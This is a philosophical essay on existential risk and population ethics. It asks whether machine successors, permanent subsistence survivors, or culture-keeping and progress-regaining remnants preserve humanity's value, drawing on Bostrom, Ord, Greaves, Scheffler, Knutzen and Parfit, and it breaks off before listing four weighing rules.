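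Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so for him humanity could survive in this case. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what is worth valuing, and says that changing into something else might be very desirable, depending on what it was. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he wants the word "humanity" to include them.

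*Are existential risks just about humanity?* also discusses moral agents who are neither human nor descended from humans. Ord's reason seems to apply to them too. If what matters is that someone in the universe can see what is right and act on it, a distant alien civilisation would be enough, and human extinction would be a much smaller loss if there were many such civilisations.

Finneron-Burns thinks that writers like these care less about human beings than about what human beings can do. She points out that their view might make it more important to ensure that good successors exist than to delay human extinction, since humans will almost certainly die out eventually. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial minds would have much better lives than humans, humanity should bring about its own extinction to free resources for those minds.

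The total view leads in the same direction if the machines are conscious and happy, since it doesn't matter whose well-being is counted. If they aren't conscious, their operas add no value on this view. The final-value view could go either way. Every ability on Frick's list could continue in a machine, but his view appeals to the thought that a thing of final value is worth keeping even when something else could do the same job, as an original painting is worth saving from a fire even if a perfect copy exists. Cohen's conservatism, as Mogensen interprets it, would favour successors who closely resemble people now alive, and so would favour uploaded people over an artificial intelligence not modelled on a human being.

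Finneron-Burns counts neither. On her definition, replacing humans with machines ends humanity, even if the machines can do everything that humans could. She accepts that she must then explain why human bodies matter, and she takes her explanation from Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos, she says, it would make no difference whether humans or robots had these abilities, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

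Williams goes further and argues that there is no cosmic point of view, so the cosmos is neither concerned about human beings nor indifferent to them. He thinks people who feel small beneath the stars confuse the idea that human life fails a test of cosmic importance with the idea that there is no such test. Human beings are important to human beings, and Williams sees no higher authority that could overrule them. So anyone who says machines would be "just as good" has to explain whose point of view they mean.

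Williams tests this with a story about aliens who are wise, kind and good at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, where necessary, of parts of their culture. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Humans who had rejected loyalty to their species as a prejudice might have to agree. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

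Other philosophers have defended Williams. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) examines his argument as an answer to transhumanists, who favour enhancing human beings and tend to think that belonging to the species is nothing special. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends it against Singer and Julian Savulescu, who object, among other things, that species membership is arbitrary and that favouring one's own species is more like racism than Williams admits. On the comparison with racism, Williams himself argued that racists, when challenged, resort to false claims about other people's abilities, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support.

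Even if Williams is right, his argument supports only part of what Finneron-Burns wants. His aliens are strangers to us, but an uploaded person might remember her human childhood and ask after her sister, and many people would feel more kinship with her than with a human they had never met. So partiality to our own kind doesn't clearly exclude uploaded people, though it may exclude machines with no human past.

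Finneron-Burns also concludes that the continuation of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction, but partiality doesn't imply this. A mother who loves her own children most can still be glad that other people's children will live after hers have died. Similarly, someone could prefer a human future to any other and still think a civilisation of thoughtful machines better than an empty planet.

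Lavazza and Vilaça propose a case in which humanity can leave behind either non-human successors or nobody. The Earth becomes uninhabitable for carbon-based life, and people consider building successors out of silicon. They would give an artificial intelligence as much human knowledge as possible and train it to behave as human beings typically do, without uploading anyone. In reply, the philosopher Walter Glannon has asked whether creating such beings could have any value. It might not if they had no experiences, because they would then be closer to a record of humanity than to successors. Even if they had good experiences, Finneron-Burns's view would give the people who built them no reason to prefer a planet with these successors to a planet with nobody.

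## Survivors who live at subsistence level for ever

Suppose instead that the survivors keep their reason and their memories, and that they grow to ten million within a few centuries. They live by foraging and a little farming. They trade, sing, quarrel about justice and teach their children. They never build another engine, and their descendants live in the same way for a million years before dying out.

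Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would both count what happened to these survivors as an existential catastrophe, though nobody would say it made humanity extinct. The survivors might even satisfy Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity, at least in years good enough for them to flourish.

### Collapse without recovery

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, divides these risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In shrieks and whimpers, humanity develops into something far more capable, which Bostrom calls posthumanity, but achieves little of what was worth having. In a crunch, humanity permanently loses the chance to reach posthumanity, "although human life continues in some form". One example is a primitive society that lives on without ever regaining the present level of technology. A worldwide dark age that eventually ends is not a crunch, because humanity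 can recover from it.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) uses a different category, permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Maturity means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Stagnation has three forms. In unrecovered collapse, people never regain much of what they lost. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level. In recurrent collapse, civilization goes through a long cycle of collapsing and rebuilding. The ten million foragers are a case of unrecovered collapse, though Bostrom adds that anyone who predicts such a collapse must explain why people would not rebuild.

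Technological maturity is such a high standard that a world that kept today's hospitals, universities and aircraft for a million years, with only slight improvements, would also be stagnant. The foragers are in this category because they never reach that standard, not because they are poor.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists "a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse)" alongside extinction and permanent dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described a catastrophe that ruins the environment and reduces people "forever to the status of foragers", with only "very meager options" left. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord uses "collapse" for a return to life without agriculture, so a remnant that farmed for ever might not fit the label. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds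 its present state, then merely locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. Permanent subsistence farming would lock in a poorer state, so it would still count as one.

Bostrom uses the term "unrecovered" for a collapse, while Ord uses "unrecoverable". If survivors could rebuild but never do, only Bostrom's term applies.

### Ten trillion years of life

A population of ten million that lasted a million years would live 10 trillion years of life in total, as many as eight billion people live in 1,250 years. If people lived to 40 on average, there would be 250 billion of them, about twice as many as have ever been born. A million years is not an extravagant guess, since Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about that long left if it lasted as long as a typical species.

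If each of the catastrophe's eight billion victims lost 40 years of life, the survivors' descendants would together live about thirty times as many years as the victims lost. So on the total view, if the descendants' lives are good, their future is far better than extinction, but it is still a tiny fraction of what was possible. The last three rows of this table use estimates from Bostrom, who offers the last two as lower bounds.

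| Future that might have happened | Years of life | Share the foragers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people for a million years | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 800 |
| One billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Minds run on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 1 in 10⁴¹ |

In the first and most modest row, extinction is worth 0, the foragers' future is worth 1 and peace is worth 800. The foragers' future contains more human life than all of history so far, so losing it would be terrible. But a catastrophe that takes humanity from 800 to 1 does more than 99.8% of the damage that extinction would do.

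Ignoring the comparison with extinction can lead to mistakes. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Suppose a war is certain, and a shelter could guarantee that some foragers survive but could never help them rebuild. Under maxipok, the shelter has no value, since neither extinction nor permanent subsistence is OK. On the total view, the shelter is worth as much as a 1-in-800 chance of peace.

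Bostrom says maxipok is not absolutely valid, and in practice the error from following it may be small. A shelter that also gave the survivors a 0.5% chance of full recovery would add four units of expected value, four times as much as the guarantee of subsistence.

Farmers would preserve much more value than foragers, because farming feeds more people from the same land. If a billion farmers lived for a million years, and lived as well as people at peace, their future would be worth 100 on this scale.

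### Looking back from the end, or forward from the collapse

Greaves compares several definitions of existential catastrophe. One is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition excludes both the foragers and the farmers, so Greaves looks for a broader one.

Another definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves leaves the threshold vague, suggesting that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. The foragers have lost 799 parts in 800, which exceeds both thresholds. The farmers have lost 87.5%, so their collapse is an existential catastrophe by the 50% standard but not by the 90% standard.

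Nobody can be sure how this definition applies until the end, because there may always be some chance that people will recover. On the day after the collapse, people can only estimate what is to come. Greaves therefore also considers a loss of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Let q be the chance of full recovery, and suppose that the only alternative is the foragers' future. The expected value on that day is

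800q + 1 × (1 − q).

Compared with a secure peace, this is a loss of more than 90% if q is below about 10%, and of more than half if q is below about 50%. Whether the collapse counts can then depend on whether we look forward from the day after it or back from the end:

| Chance of recovery on the day after | Survivors recover | Survivors never recover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Existential catastrophe looking forward only | Existential catastrophe both ways |
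| 60% | Neither | Existential catastrophe looking back only |

Greaves can describe survivors who recover against the odds as having suffered an existential catastrophe and later enjoyed an existential eucatastrophe. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt use the latter term for an event that improves humanity's prospects about as much as an existential catastrophe damages them.

Survivors who had a 60% chance of recovering but never did are harder to describe. They lose nearly everything, yet no existential catastrophe has happened by the day after the collapse. One may have happened later. Greaves discusses a version of the definition based on objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone believes. On this version, an existential catastrophe has happened between two dates if the expected value has fallen far enough between them. If the chance of recovery falls gradually from 60% to almost nothing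 over five thousand years, as mines flood and manuals rot, an existential catastrophe happens during that time, even though no single year is disastrous and people may be content throughout.

The survivors' evidence may also be misleading. Suppose they reasonably believe they have a 60% chance of recovery, but the old civilisation used up a metal they need, and the real chance is close to zero. The collapse was then an existential catastrophe from the start if judged by objective chances, but not if judged by the survivors' evidence. If explorers report three centuries later that the metal is gone, it would be odd to call their report the catastrophe, since the loss had already happened.

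Greaves raises this problem using the example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. Her solution is to consider what an event would cause and ignore what it would be evidence for. The explorers' report does not use up any metal, so by this test it isn't a catastrophe.

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. If potential means the best future still open to humanity, even a 1% chance of recovery leaves the potential of surviving foragers intact. Ord can't mean this, because he counts collapses that leave "some remote chance of recovery" as existential catastrophes. Greaves concludes that potential, sensibly understood, amounts to expected value.

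Greaves also considers and rejects a third reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as possible. This reading would exclude many of the disasters that worry people, such as permanent tyrannies, which are disasters because people act badly. For a remnant, however, it reflects a real difference between survivors who cannot rebuild and survivors who could but would rather not.

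### How good the lives would have to be

People at subsistence level might not live as well as people at peace, although the calculations so far are based on the assumption that they do. In most societies without modern medicine, roughly half of all children died before growing up.

Suppose a year of the foragers' lives is worth a fifth as much as a year at peace. Their 10 trillion years are then worth 2 trillion years at peace. On the total view, this is better than eight billion people living excellent lives for 200 years and then painlessly dying out, which is worth 1.6 trillion. Many people would prefer the 200 years. They may think, like the critics that *Population Ethics* describes, that the total view goes too far in trading quality for quantity.

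John Broome has defended a form of critical-level theory, on which adding people can make an outcome worse even if their lives are worth living. Frick points out that the critical level may be considerably higher than the level of a life barely worth living. If the critical level is a lifetime well-being of 5 and the foragers average 3, each of them counts as −2 on average, and the survival of all 250 billion is far worse than extinction. This is hard to accept about people who are glad to be alive, and it may be a better reason to doubt so high a critical level than to regret that the foragers survived.

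The worst lives may matter more than the average. *The weight of suffering* (2022) examines an argument that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering of a certain depth. Its first main premise is that adding any number of happy lives makes things worse if enough lives that are not worth living are added with them. Its second is, roughly, that some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Since enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any happy population, and some number of terrible lives is worse still, those terrible lives outweigh it too.

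If one forager in a thousand had a terrible life, there would be 250 million such lives over the million years. That might be enough to make extinction better, but the same argument applies to peace. A population of eight billion, with each person living for 80 years, would amount to 100 trillion lives over the same period. Peace would therefore contain fewer terrible lives than the foragers' future only if fewer than one in 400,000 were terrible.

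In Finneron-Burns's case, everyone is miserable, perhaps under a totalitarian world government or after a climate catastrophe, so these difficulties about averages and exceptions do not arise. On the total view, survival is then worse than extinction, and a million years of it is far worse than a century. She adds that people need not be utilitarians to agree, since suffering is usually bad on other theories too, and extinction would end it and ensure that nobody else had to endure it. She allows that someone who values the species apart from how its members fare could see some good in its survival. That value would have to be very great to justify a million years of misery.

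Frick does not value survival unconditionally, since he wants humanity to flourish and not merely survive. Most subsistence societies would fall somewhere between misery and flourishing. Villagers who lose children to fever but also dance at weddings are not simply miserable, and whether they flourish depends on more than whether they have electricity.

Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom as saying that a small population that "ekes out a miserable existence" would be an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's full sentence, these people live in a wrecked ecosystem and have "great but unused technological capabilities". He classes this as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential, not as stagnation. It is easy to agree that something has gone badly wrong when people have such technology and still live in misery. Agreeing with this doesn't commit anyone to saying the same about people who lack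 the technology, and still less about those whose lives are good.

Someone who is neutral about extra happy lives may see little wrong with permanent subsistence, beyond the deaths and hardship of the collapse itself. Ord suggests that even people who think the existence of future people does not matter in itself will want to prevent a collapse. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, thinks this is overstated. On the procreation asymmetry, miserable future lives are a reason to prevent a collapse, but if the descendants' lives are worth living, they may give us little reason to prevent it. As with Parfit's risky energy policy, different people would have been born in a rich world, so the descendants would not themselves have been better off in it.

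### Whether life without industry is a failure

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition builds a technological ideal into what should be a measure of disaster. They trace this ideal to the beliefs that moving beyond present human nature has value, that people should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They imagine humanity living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be.

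Bostrom's own arithmetic strengthens the objection. To show how much an existential catastrophe could destroy, he begins with a conservative estimate of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. A stagnant humanity of a billion farmers could live as many lives as this estimate counts as lost. The estimate is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it shows that stagnation is comparably bad only if people with more advanced technology would live much better, last much longer, or spread into space or computers. Bostrom does expect future lives to be considerably better than today's, partly because of technology.

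Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined and proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then take its time to reflect on what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They also see no explanation of why agriculture, cities, writing or states should bring people closer to it. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality might prefer some bands of foragers to most empires.

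Some anthropologists have defended foraging more directly. In the 1960s Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society", because they wanted little and could get it with little work. He relied partly on Richard Lee's fieldwork in the Kalahari, where adults seemed to spend only two or three days a week getting food. Lee later included toolmaking and housework, which brought the total to about 40 hours a week. Even so, many foragers and farmers have lived up to their own ideas of a good hunt, a good harvest and a good marriage, and their lives were not failed attempts to build an industrial society.

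This is a convincing reason not to call their lives failures, but a less convincing reason not to call the collapse a catastrophe, because that depends on what people lost. Losing a hand is a disaster for a pianist, even if she goes on to have an excellent life as a teacher.

Bostrom could accept much of this. He defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and says that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition, be bad all things considered. That answers the charge that the definition condemns the foragers. But it also means that calling their situation an existential catastrophe is not in itself a reason to prevent it. The case for prevention rests on Bostrom's separate claim that the loss is enormous.

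Ord considers why anyone would call a future a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best. He compares such a future to that of a child whose parents choose not to educate them. The child does not suffer immediately, but the results may be catastrophic later. The comparison works best for a child who grows up illiterate in a world full of books, whereas a forager's child gets years of training in exactly what her life requires. The uneducated child also grows into an adult who would have been better off with schooling, but the foragers' descendants would not have existed without the collapse.

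A simpler reply is that people do not need to care about space travel or digital minds to want medicine that lets parents expect their children to grow up. Cremer and Kemp's equitable billion years could include vaccines and antibiotics, because it rules out only major new progress, but the foragers' million years could not. The critique is therefore more persuasive about a humanity that stops near today's level of technology than about one that falls back to subsistence.

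A subsistence society may also be more fragile than it looks. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket, which can stand on its launch pad for a long time, though wind and weather will eventually destroy it. It can also last in space, but in mid-air it soon runs out of fuel. Permanent foragers would be on the launch pad, unable to deflect an asteroid or to leave before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. But critics of industry can also use the comparison, because Bostrom puts present-day humanity in mid-air and thinks that most of the existential risk in the coming century comes from human activity, especially new technology.

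Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty depends least on the technological ideal. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to act on the answer. Some members of a rich and free society could take up foraging if the society decided it was the best way to live, but foragers could not provide open-heart surgery if they decided the best life included it. Cremer and Kemp grant that one could reasonably object to some disasters for removing many plausibly good options.

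Industrial societies remove options too. They have turned much of the land that foragers need into fields and cities, and people who gave up machines might be unable to defend what was left. Technology also opens some terrible options, such as a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

The size of the loss depends on what people would have done with their options. Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Mogensen comments that "might" falls far short of "will". Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argues that even if humanity survives, it will probably get only a small fraction of the value it could have had. If peace would have brought a tenth of the value assumed earlier, it would be worth 80 instead of 800. The future with ten million foragers, worth 1, would still have lost nearly all of that value, but the one with a billion contented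 farmers, worth 100, would be better than the peaceful future.

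## Culture kept without progress, and progress regained without the old culture

A remnant could keep its inherited culture but lose its capacity for progress, or the other way round. Suppose the same catastrophe has two possible outcomes. In both, ten million people survive, and their descendants stay at about that number for the next ten thousand years.

In one outcome, the survivors are keepers. They speak the old languages, play the old music, read the old books and treat infections as the old textbooks recommend, but they never write a new song or make a discovery. In the other, the survivors are builders, who have forgotten everything from before the catastrophe. They invent new languages, and after several thousand years they have their own physics, literature and music. Suppose total well-being is the same in both outcomes, because the builders' early generations have harder lives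 than the keepers and their later generations have easier ones.

On the total view, these outcomes are then equally good. They are also equally good on an average view, because the same number of people live in each. Frick's final-value view doesn't clearly separate them either, since both groups have language, reason, art and a moral sense. So anyone who thinks one outcome is the greater success must care about something more specific than how many people live, how well they live and what they are capable of.

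### What people alive now would want carried on

Many people alive today would probably feel closer to the keepers. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, offers an explanation. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be dismayed, partly because everything they treasure would disappear at once. Few, he thinks, would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, or would add up all the joy and misery the asteroid would prevent before deciding whether to be upset.

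Scheffler concludes that valuing has a conservative side, in that wanting a thing to last is very nearly part of what it means to value it. On his account, valuing a thing involves believing that it is valuable, having feelings about it, sensing that those feelings are deserved, and seeing reasons to act for its sake. Someone who values Welsh hymns, for example, is sad when a chapel choir closes and sees a reason to help keep it open.

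Since people die, they cannot protect what they value for long on their own. Traditions are meant to preserve things for longer than one lifetime, and people who take part in them can see themselves as looking after values that others will later share. This also makes the future feel less foreign. Scheffler compares such a future to "a party one had to leave early" rather than a gathering of strangers. In this comparison, we would know the keepers from the party, while the builders would be strangers.

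But Scheffler doesn't think future people matter only as carriers of our values. If they did, human beings without our values would be no comfort, and non-human persons who shared our values might do just as well. He thinks most people want humanity to survive even though they know its values and cultures will change, sometimes in ways they would dislike. He supports this with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and the last generation grows old. Nobody has to die early, yet people lose interest in almost everything, including sex, books and food. News that the builders were coming would presumably relieve much of that despair.

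One of his examples also makes the keepers less attractive. Cancer research would lose much of its point if the Earth were about to end, because a cure may be far off and would mostly benefit people not yet born. A researcher who learned that the keepers would inherit the Earth would have a similar problem, since they would read her papers for ten thousand years and never find the cure. The builders might find it, but without her help. She should hope for the builders if she mainly wants people to stop dying of cancer, but neither outcome would satisfy her if she mainly wants her own work to contribute to a cure.

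The title of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's commentary on the lectures distinguishes between preserving the valued and preserving valuing. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks people's dismay really comes from the loss of a general human practice rather than the destruction of particular projects. The builders lose what people used to value, but they still value things. If valuing matters most, the keepers' advantage is small.

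Different people also have different attachments. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) says that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our existing attachments rather than from a duty to promote the good. The builders will become attached to their own songs once they have them, and the keepers' world would contain nothing they love. So his view explains why people alive before the catastrophe might hope for the keepers, but it doesn't show that the keepers' world is better. It might not even give all of those people the same hope, since a Welsh speaker would get little comfort from keepers who had preserved only Portuguese.

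### Getting nearer to a goal

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) points out that if preserving what people value is the main concern, culture might as well stay the same forever. People who happen to value progress would want more, but progress has no special place in Scheffler's account. Knutzen instead develops an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett.

In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will be miserable, not because a merely possible person is threatened. He denied that the happiness a possible person would have is a reason to create them. He still thought it would be a shame if the human story ended soon, because it includes "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen looks for a reason in it that other people could share.

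The proposal depends on distinguishing two kinds of value. Something has perpetuation-value if it is good to keep it going, and progress-value if it is good to bring it nearer to a goal. A project can have progress-value only if it has a goal worth reaching for some reason other than finishing what one has started. For example, being halfway up a pointless climb doesn't give a climber a reason to complete it.

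Knutzen describes the goal of science as the systematic comprehension of nature, which people can get closer to even if they never reach it. Art doesn't seem to have a goal. Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". If art has no goal, we can sensibly ask whether people should continue it, but not whether they should complete it. Knutzen allows that art might still contribute to something that does have a goal, such as understanding human nature.

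The keepers can therefore preserve the old art without falling behind, though they miss whatever new works they might have made. But in science, they have stopped with discoveries still to make. Knutzen thinks it would obviously be meaningful to find a single theory of all physical forces, or to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if such discoveries never made anyone better off.

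Someone who cares only about well-being will disagree, and Knutzen considers a good example that supports their view. Suppose people spread out across the Earth holding lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it and nobody enjoys taking part. That would be pointless, and perhaps progress that benefits nobody is pointless too. Knutzen replies that science is organised around something of real value, and that people can take part in it, identify with it and find meaning in it. This explains how science differs from the lights, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks understanding matters only when it improves someone's life.

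Even if progress matters in itself, the builders' outcome is not necessarily better than the keepers'. Suppose a complete understanding of nature is 100, and science had reached 30 when the catastrophe happened. The keepers stay at 30, while the builders start at 0 and know less than the keepers for much of their history. The builders take humanity further only if they pass 30. If they finish at 25, they have made a great deal of progress but have never come as close to a complete understanding as the keepers already were.

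It is also unclear whether the builders are continuing our project. Knutzen says that what matters is advancing projects already "up and running", and compares them to a relay race lasting many lifetimes. The catastrophe ends our race, and the builders start a new one without knowing about ours. If a project is defined by its goal alone, the builders' physics is the same project as ours, because both try to understand nature. But if a project also requires later people to build on earlier work, ours ended with the catastrophe.

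Defining the project by its goal seems more sensible here. Knutzen says it doesn't matter which people continue the project, and that it would be narcissistic to care mostly about our own contribution. If the builders discovered how life began, it would be odd to consider this a lesser achievement for humanity because they had never heard of Darwin.

The builders might also create a more just society than the keepers, who can't change the laws they inherited. Knutzen treats justice differently from knowledge. The importance of feeding everyone is a reason to make sure existing people have enough to eat, but not a reason for people to exist. By the same reasoning, greater justice could make the builders' world preferable to the keepers' without being a reason to prefer either to an empty world.

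Knutzen admits a limitation of the view. If humanity finished all its worthwhile projects, or had never begun any, progress-value would give no reason for humanity to continue. Builders who completed science and had no other unfinished business could die out without any loss of this kind. More strangely, although the keepers have plenty of unfinished business, they will never do any of it, so by this measure alone nothing would be lost if they died out tomorrow.

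Knutzen doesn't accept that conclusion about human extinction overall, because Knutzen treats progress-value as only one reason among several. The keepers' friendships, concerts and happy childhoods could also be worth continuing. So progress-value may give the builders an advantage, but it can't explain most of what would be good about either group's survival.

### Keeping the best things in life

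Parfit's perfectionism is a view about which goods can make up for the loss of others. Parfit (2004) uses it in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, to resist what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that some much larger population would be better than ten billion people, however good their lives, even if everyone in the larger population had a life barely worth living. He imagines those lives as painless but dull, with nothing good except "muzak and potatoes".

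Parfit begins with a choice about a single life. He could have a hundred years of the highest quality, or live forever on muzak and potatoes. Each dull day would be worth a little, so their sum would eventually exceed any finite amount. He would still choose the hundred years, and he concludes that no amount of the lesser good would be as good for him.

The same idea could block an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument starts with a world of excellent lives and changes it in many steps. In many of these steps, the best-off people lose a little and an equal number of much worse-off people gain a lot, so each step looks like an improvement. Yet by the end, everyone has only muzak and potatoes. Parfit supposes that Mozart's music disappears in one step, Haydn's in the next, and then Venice and Verona. A perfectionist can object at the start, because losing one of the best things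 in life can make the world worse even if people gain a great deal overall.

If the builders never wrote anything as good as Mozart, no amount of their lesser music would make up for losing him, and the argument would favour the keepers, who still have his music. But the builders might produce a composer as great, and the argument leaves open whether one great composer can make up for the loss of another.

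The keepers have also lost something important. Parfit's list of the best things in life includes the best kinds of creative activity as well as the best aesthetic experiences. The keepers can hear a great symphony and perform it creatively, but none of them will ever write one. So a perfectionist should prefer the keepers only if having the old masterpieces matters more than being able to make new ones. In science, perfectionism probably favours the builders, provided they get further than we did.

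The main difficulty is ranking the best things so highly without demanding absurd sacrifices of ordinary well-being. Parfit thinks it would be wrong to treat preventing great suffering as less important than preserving great art, however much suffering there was. He sets this problem aside by assuming that the outcomes he compares contain no such suffering, but a real remnant might suffer greatly.

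Another problem for Parfit's view is that quality declines gradually. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to see why the best music should be worth more than any amount of music that is almost as good. Near the end of the series, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody would deny the worst-off people large benefits to save that. Parfit admits that his view seems to him "at times, crazy".

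Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, tries to solve the problem of gradual decline by arguing that many comparisons are imprecise. A career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than one as a doctor, which might be no worse than one as a slightly more successful writer. But the first career is clearly worse than the third. So a series of changes, none of which makes things worse, can still end in something worse. A perfectionist therefore doesn't need to find an exact point where music stops being good enough.

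This leaves the problem of sacrifice. Parfit compares a world called Alpha, in which one group has lives at level 200 and a million times as many people have lives at level 1, with a world called Y, in which everyone is at level 2. For each person in the top group, the totals are:

Alpha: 200 + (1,000,000 × 1) = 1,000,200

Y: 1,000,001 × 2 = 2,000,002

Y has about twice as much well-being, and everyone in it has an equal share. Parfit still thinks Alpha is better, because lives at level 2 contain no art, science, deep love or real achievement. But for each person who keeps these things, a million people have only half the well-being they could have had.

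Parfit suggests two responses. One is to accept that we ought to choose Alpha. The other is that although Alpha is better, we ought to choose Y because it gives the same number of people more well-being and shares it more equally. The second response avoids the sacrifice, but it means that we should sometimes make the world worse. He leaves open which is right.

These claims are most plausible when the choice is between keeping all the best things in life and losing all of them, and much less plausible when only one art form is at stake. If the keepers had to choose between training violinists and growing enough vegetables for everyone, perfectionism would be a poor reason to train violinists, since the keepers would still have love, friendship and books.

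### Whether survivors can repay people they have forgotten

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that the past can give people reasons to continue humanity. They argue that even if everyone alive agreed to bring about human extinction, this would wrong those who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of later generations, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This conflicts with some plausible views on which an extinction that everyone alive agreed to would wrong nobody.

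Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, quotes them as saying that these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. The group that kept its culture and the group that regained progress both meet this condition, which doesn't require them to remember the dead.

That seems right for many sacrifices. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several botanists starved while guarding a collection of seeds they could have eaten. If the builders grow wheat descended from those seeds, the botanists' sacrifice helps feed them, whether or not they have heard of Leningrad. The builders can't be grateful to the botanists, but nobody could reasonably blame them for that.

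Other sacrifices do depend on memory. People who risked prison to hide banned books wanted someone to read them, and nobody will if only the builders survive. The keepers could still read the books, but they would not advance the work of anyone who ruined their health in a laboratory hoping that others would take it further. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. The keepers and builders illustrate this, because whether either group realises the benefits depends on what the person making the sacrifice was trying to achieve.

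She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, the builders owe their ancestors nothing for bringing them into existence, though they might still owe them for anything that makes their lives better, such as the wheat.

An obligation to the past therefore doesn't clearly favour either group. It may matter more to people alive when the catastrophe threatens, because they know about the sacrifices and can still choose what to save. A librarian who could have sent copies of the hidden books to a shelter but didn't bother has let someone down, unlike a builder born two thousand years later.

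### Can these values be weighed against well-being?

Fanciullo argues that views like these face a problem because they recognize another value besides well-being. The two will eventually conflict, and there seems to be no good way to decide how much the added value should count. Fanciullo criticizes Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard by name, but Knutzen and Parfit also have to say how their values compare with ordinary well-being.

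The argument uses a series of futures in which one life at a time changes from slightly good to slightly bad. In the first future, everyone's life is barely worth living, and humanity's survival seems better than extinction. In the last, everyone's life is just bad enough not to be worth living, and survival seems worse. At some point in the series, survival must stop being better than extinction.

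Suppose a future has 1,000 people, with each slightly good life counting as +1 and each slightly bad life as −1. If only well-being matters, survival is better than extinction as long as fewer than 500 lives are bad. If humanity's survival has an added value of 100, survival is better with up to 549 bad lives. If the added value is 90, the limit is 544. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one figure over another.

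Defenders could say that the added value counts only if total well-being isn't negative. But then it makes a difference only when good and bad lives balance exactly. Fanciullo points out that humanity's supposedly great value would then amount to no more than that of making one life slightly better. Defenders could instead use Parfit's idea of imprecision and say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, but they would still need to explain where that range ends and survival becomes worse.

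Fanciullo accepts that this doesn't prove such views false, since the added value might have a definite weight that nobody knows. But Fanciullo thinks we should be suspicious of that value when we could use a simpler view on which only well-being matters.

That view is simple only once someone has given each life a number. To decide whether a life is barely worth living, we have to weigh its pleasures against its pains, and perhaps love against boredom or achievement against worry. These have no exact weights either. Parfit denies that five minutes of ecstasy could be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. If a lack of exact weights is a reason to doubt that culture or progress matters, it is also a reason to doubt that the different parts of well-being matter. It seems more likely that all of them matter and that some comparisons between them have no exact answer.

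### Four rules for weighing

The keepers and builders have the same total well-being, so the original case involves no conflict. To create one, set the builders' well-being at 100 and gradually lower the keepers'. Someone who thinks inherited culture is valuable could use any of these rules:

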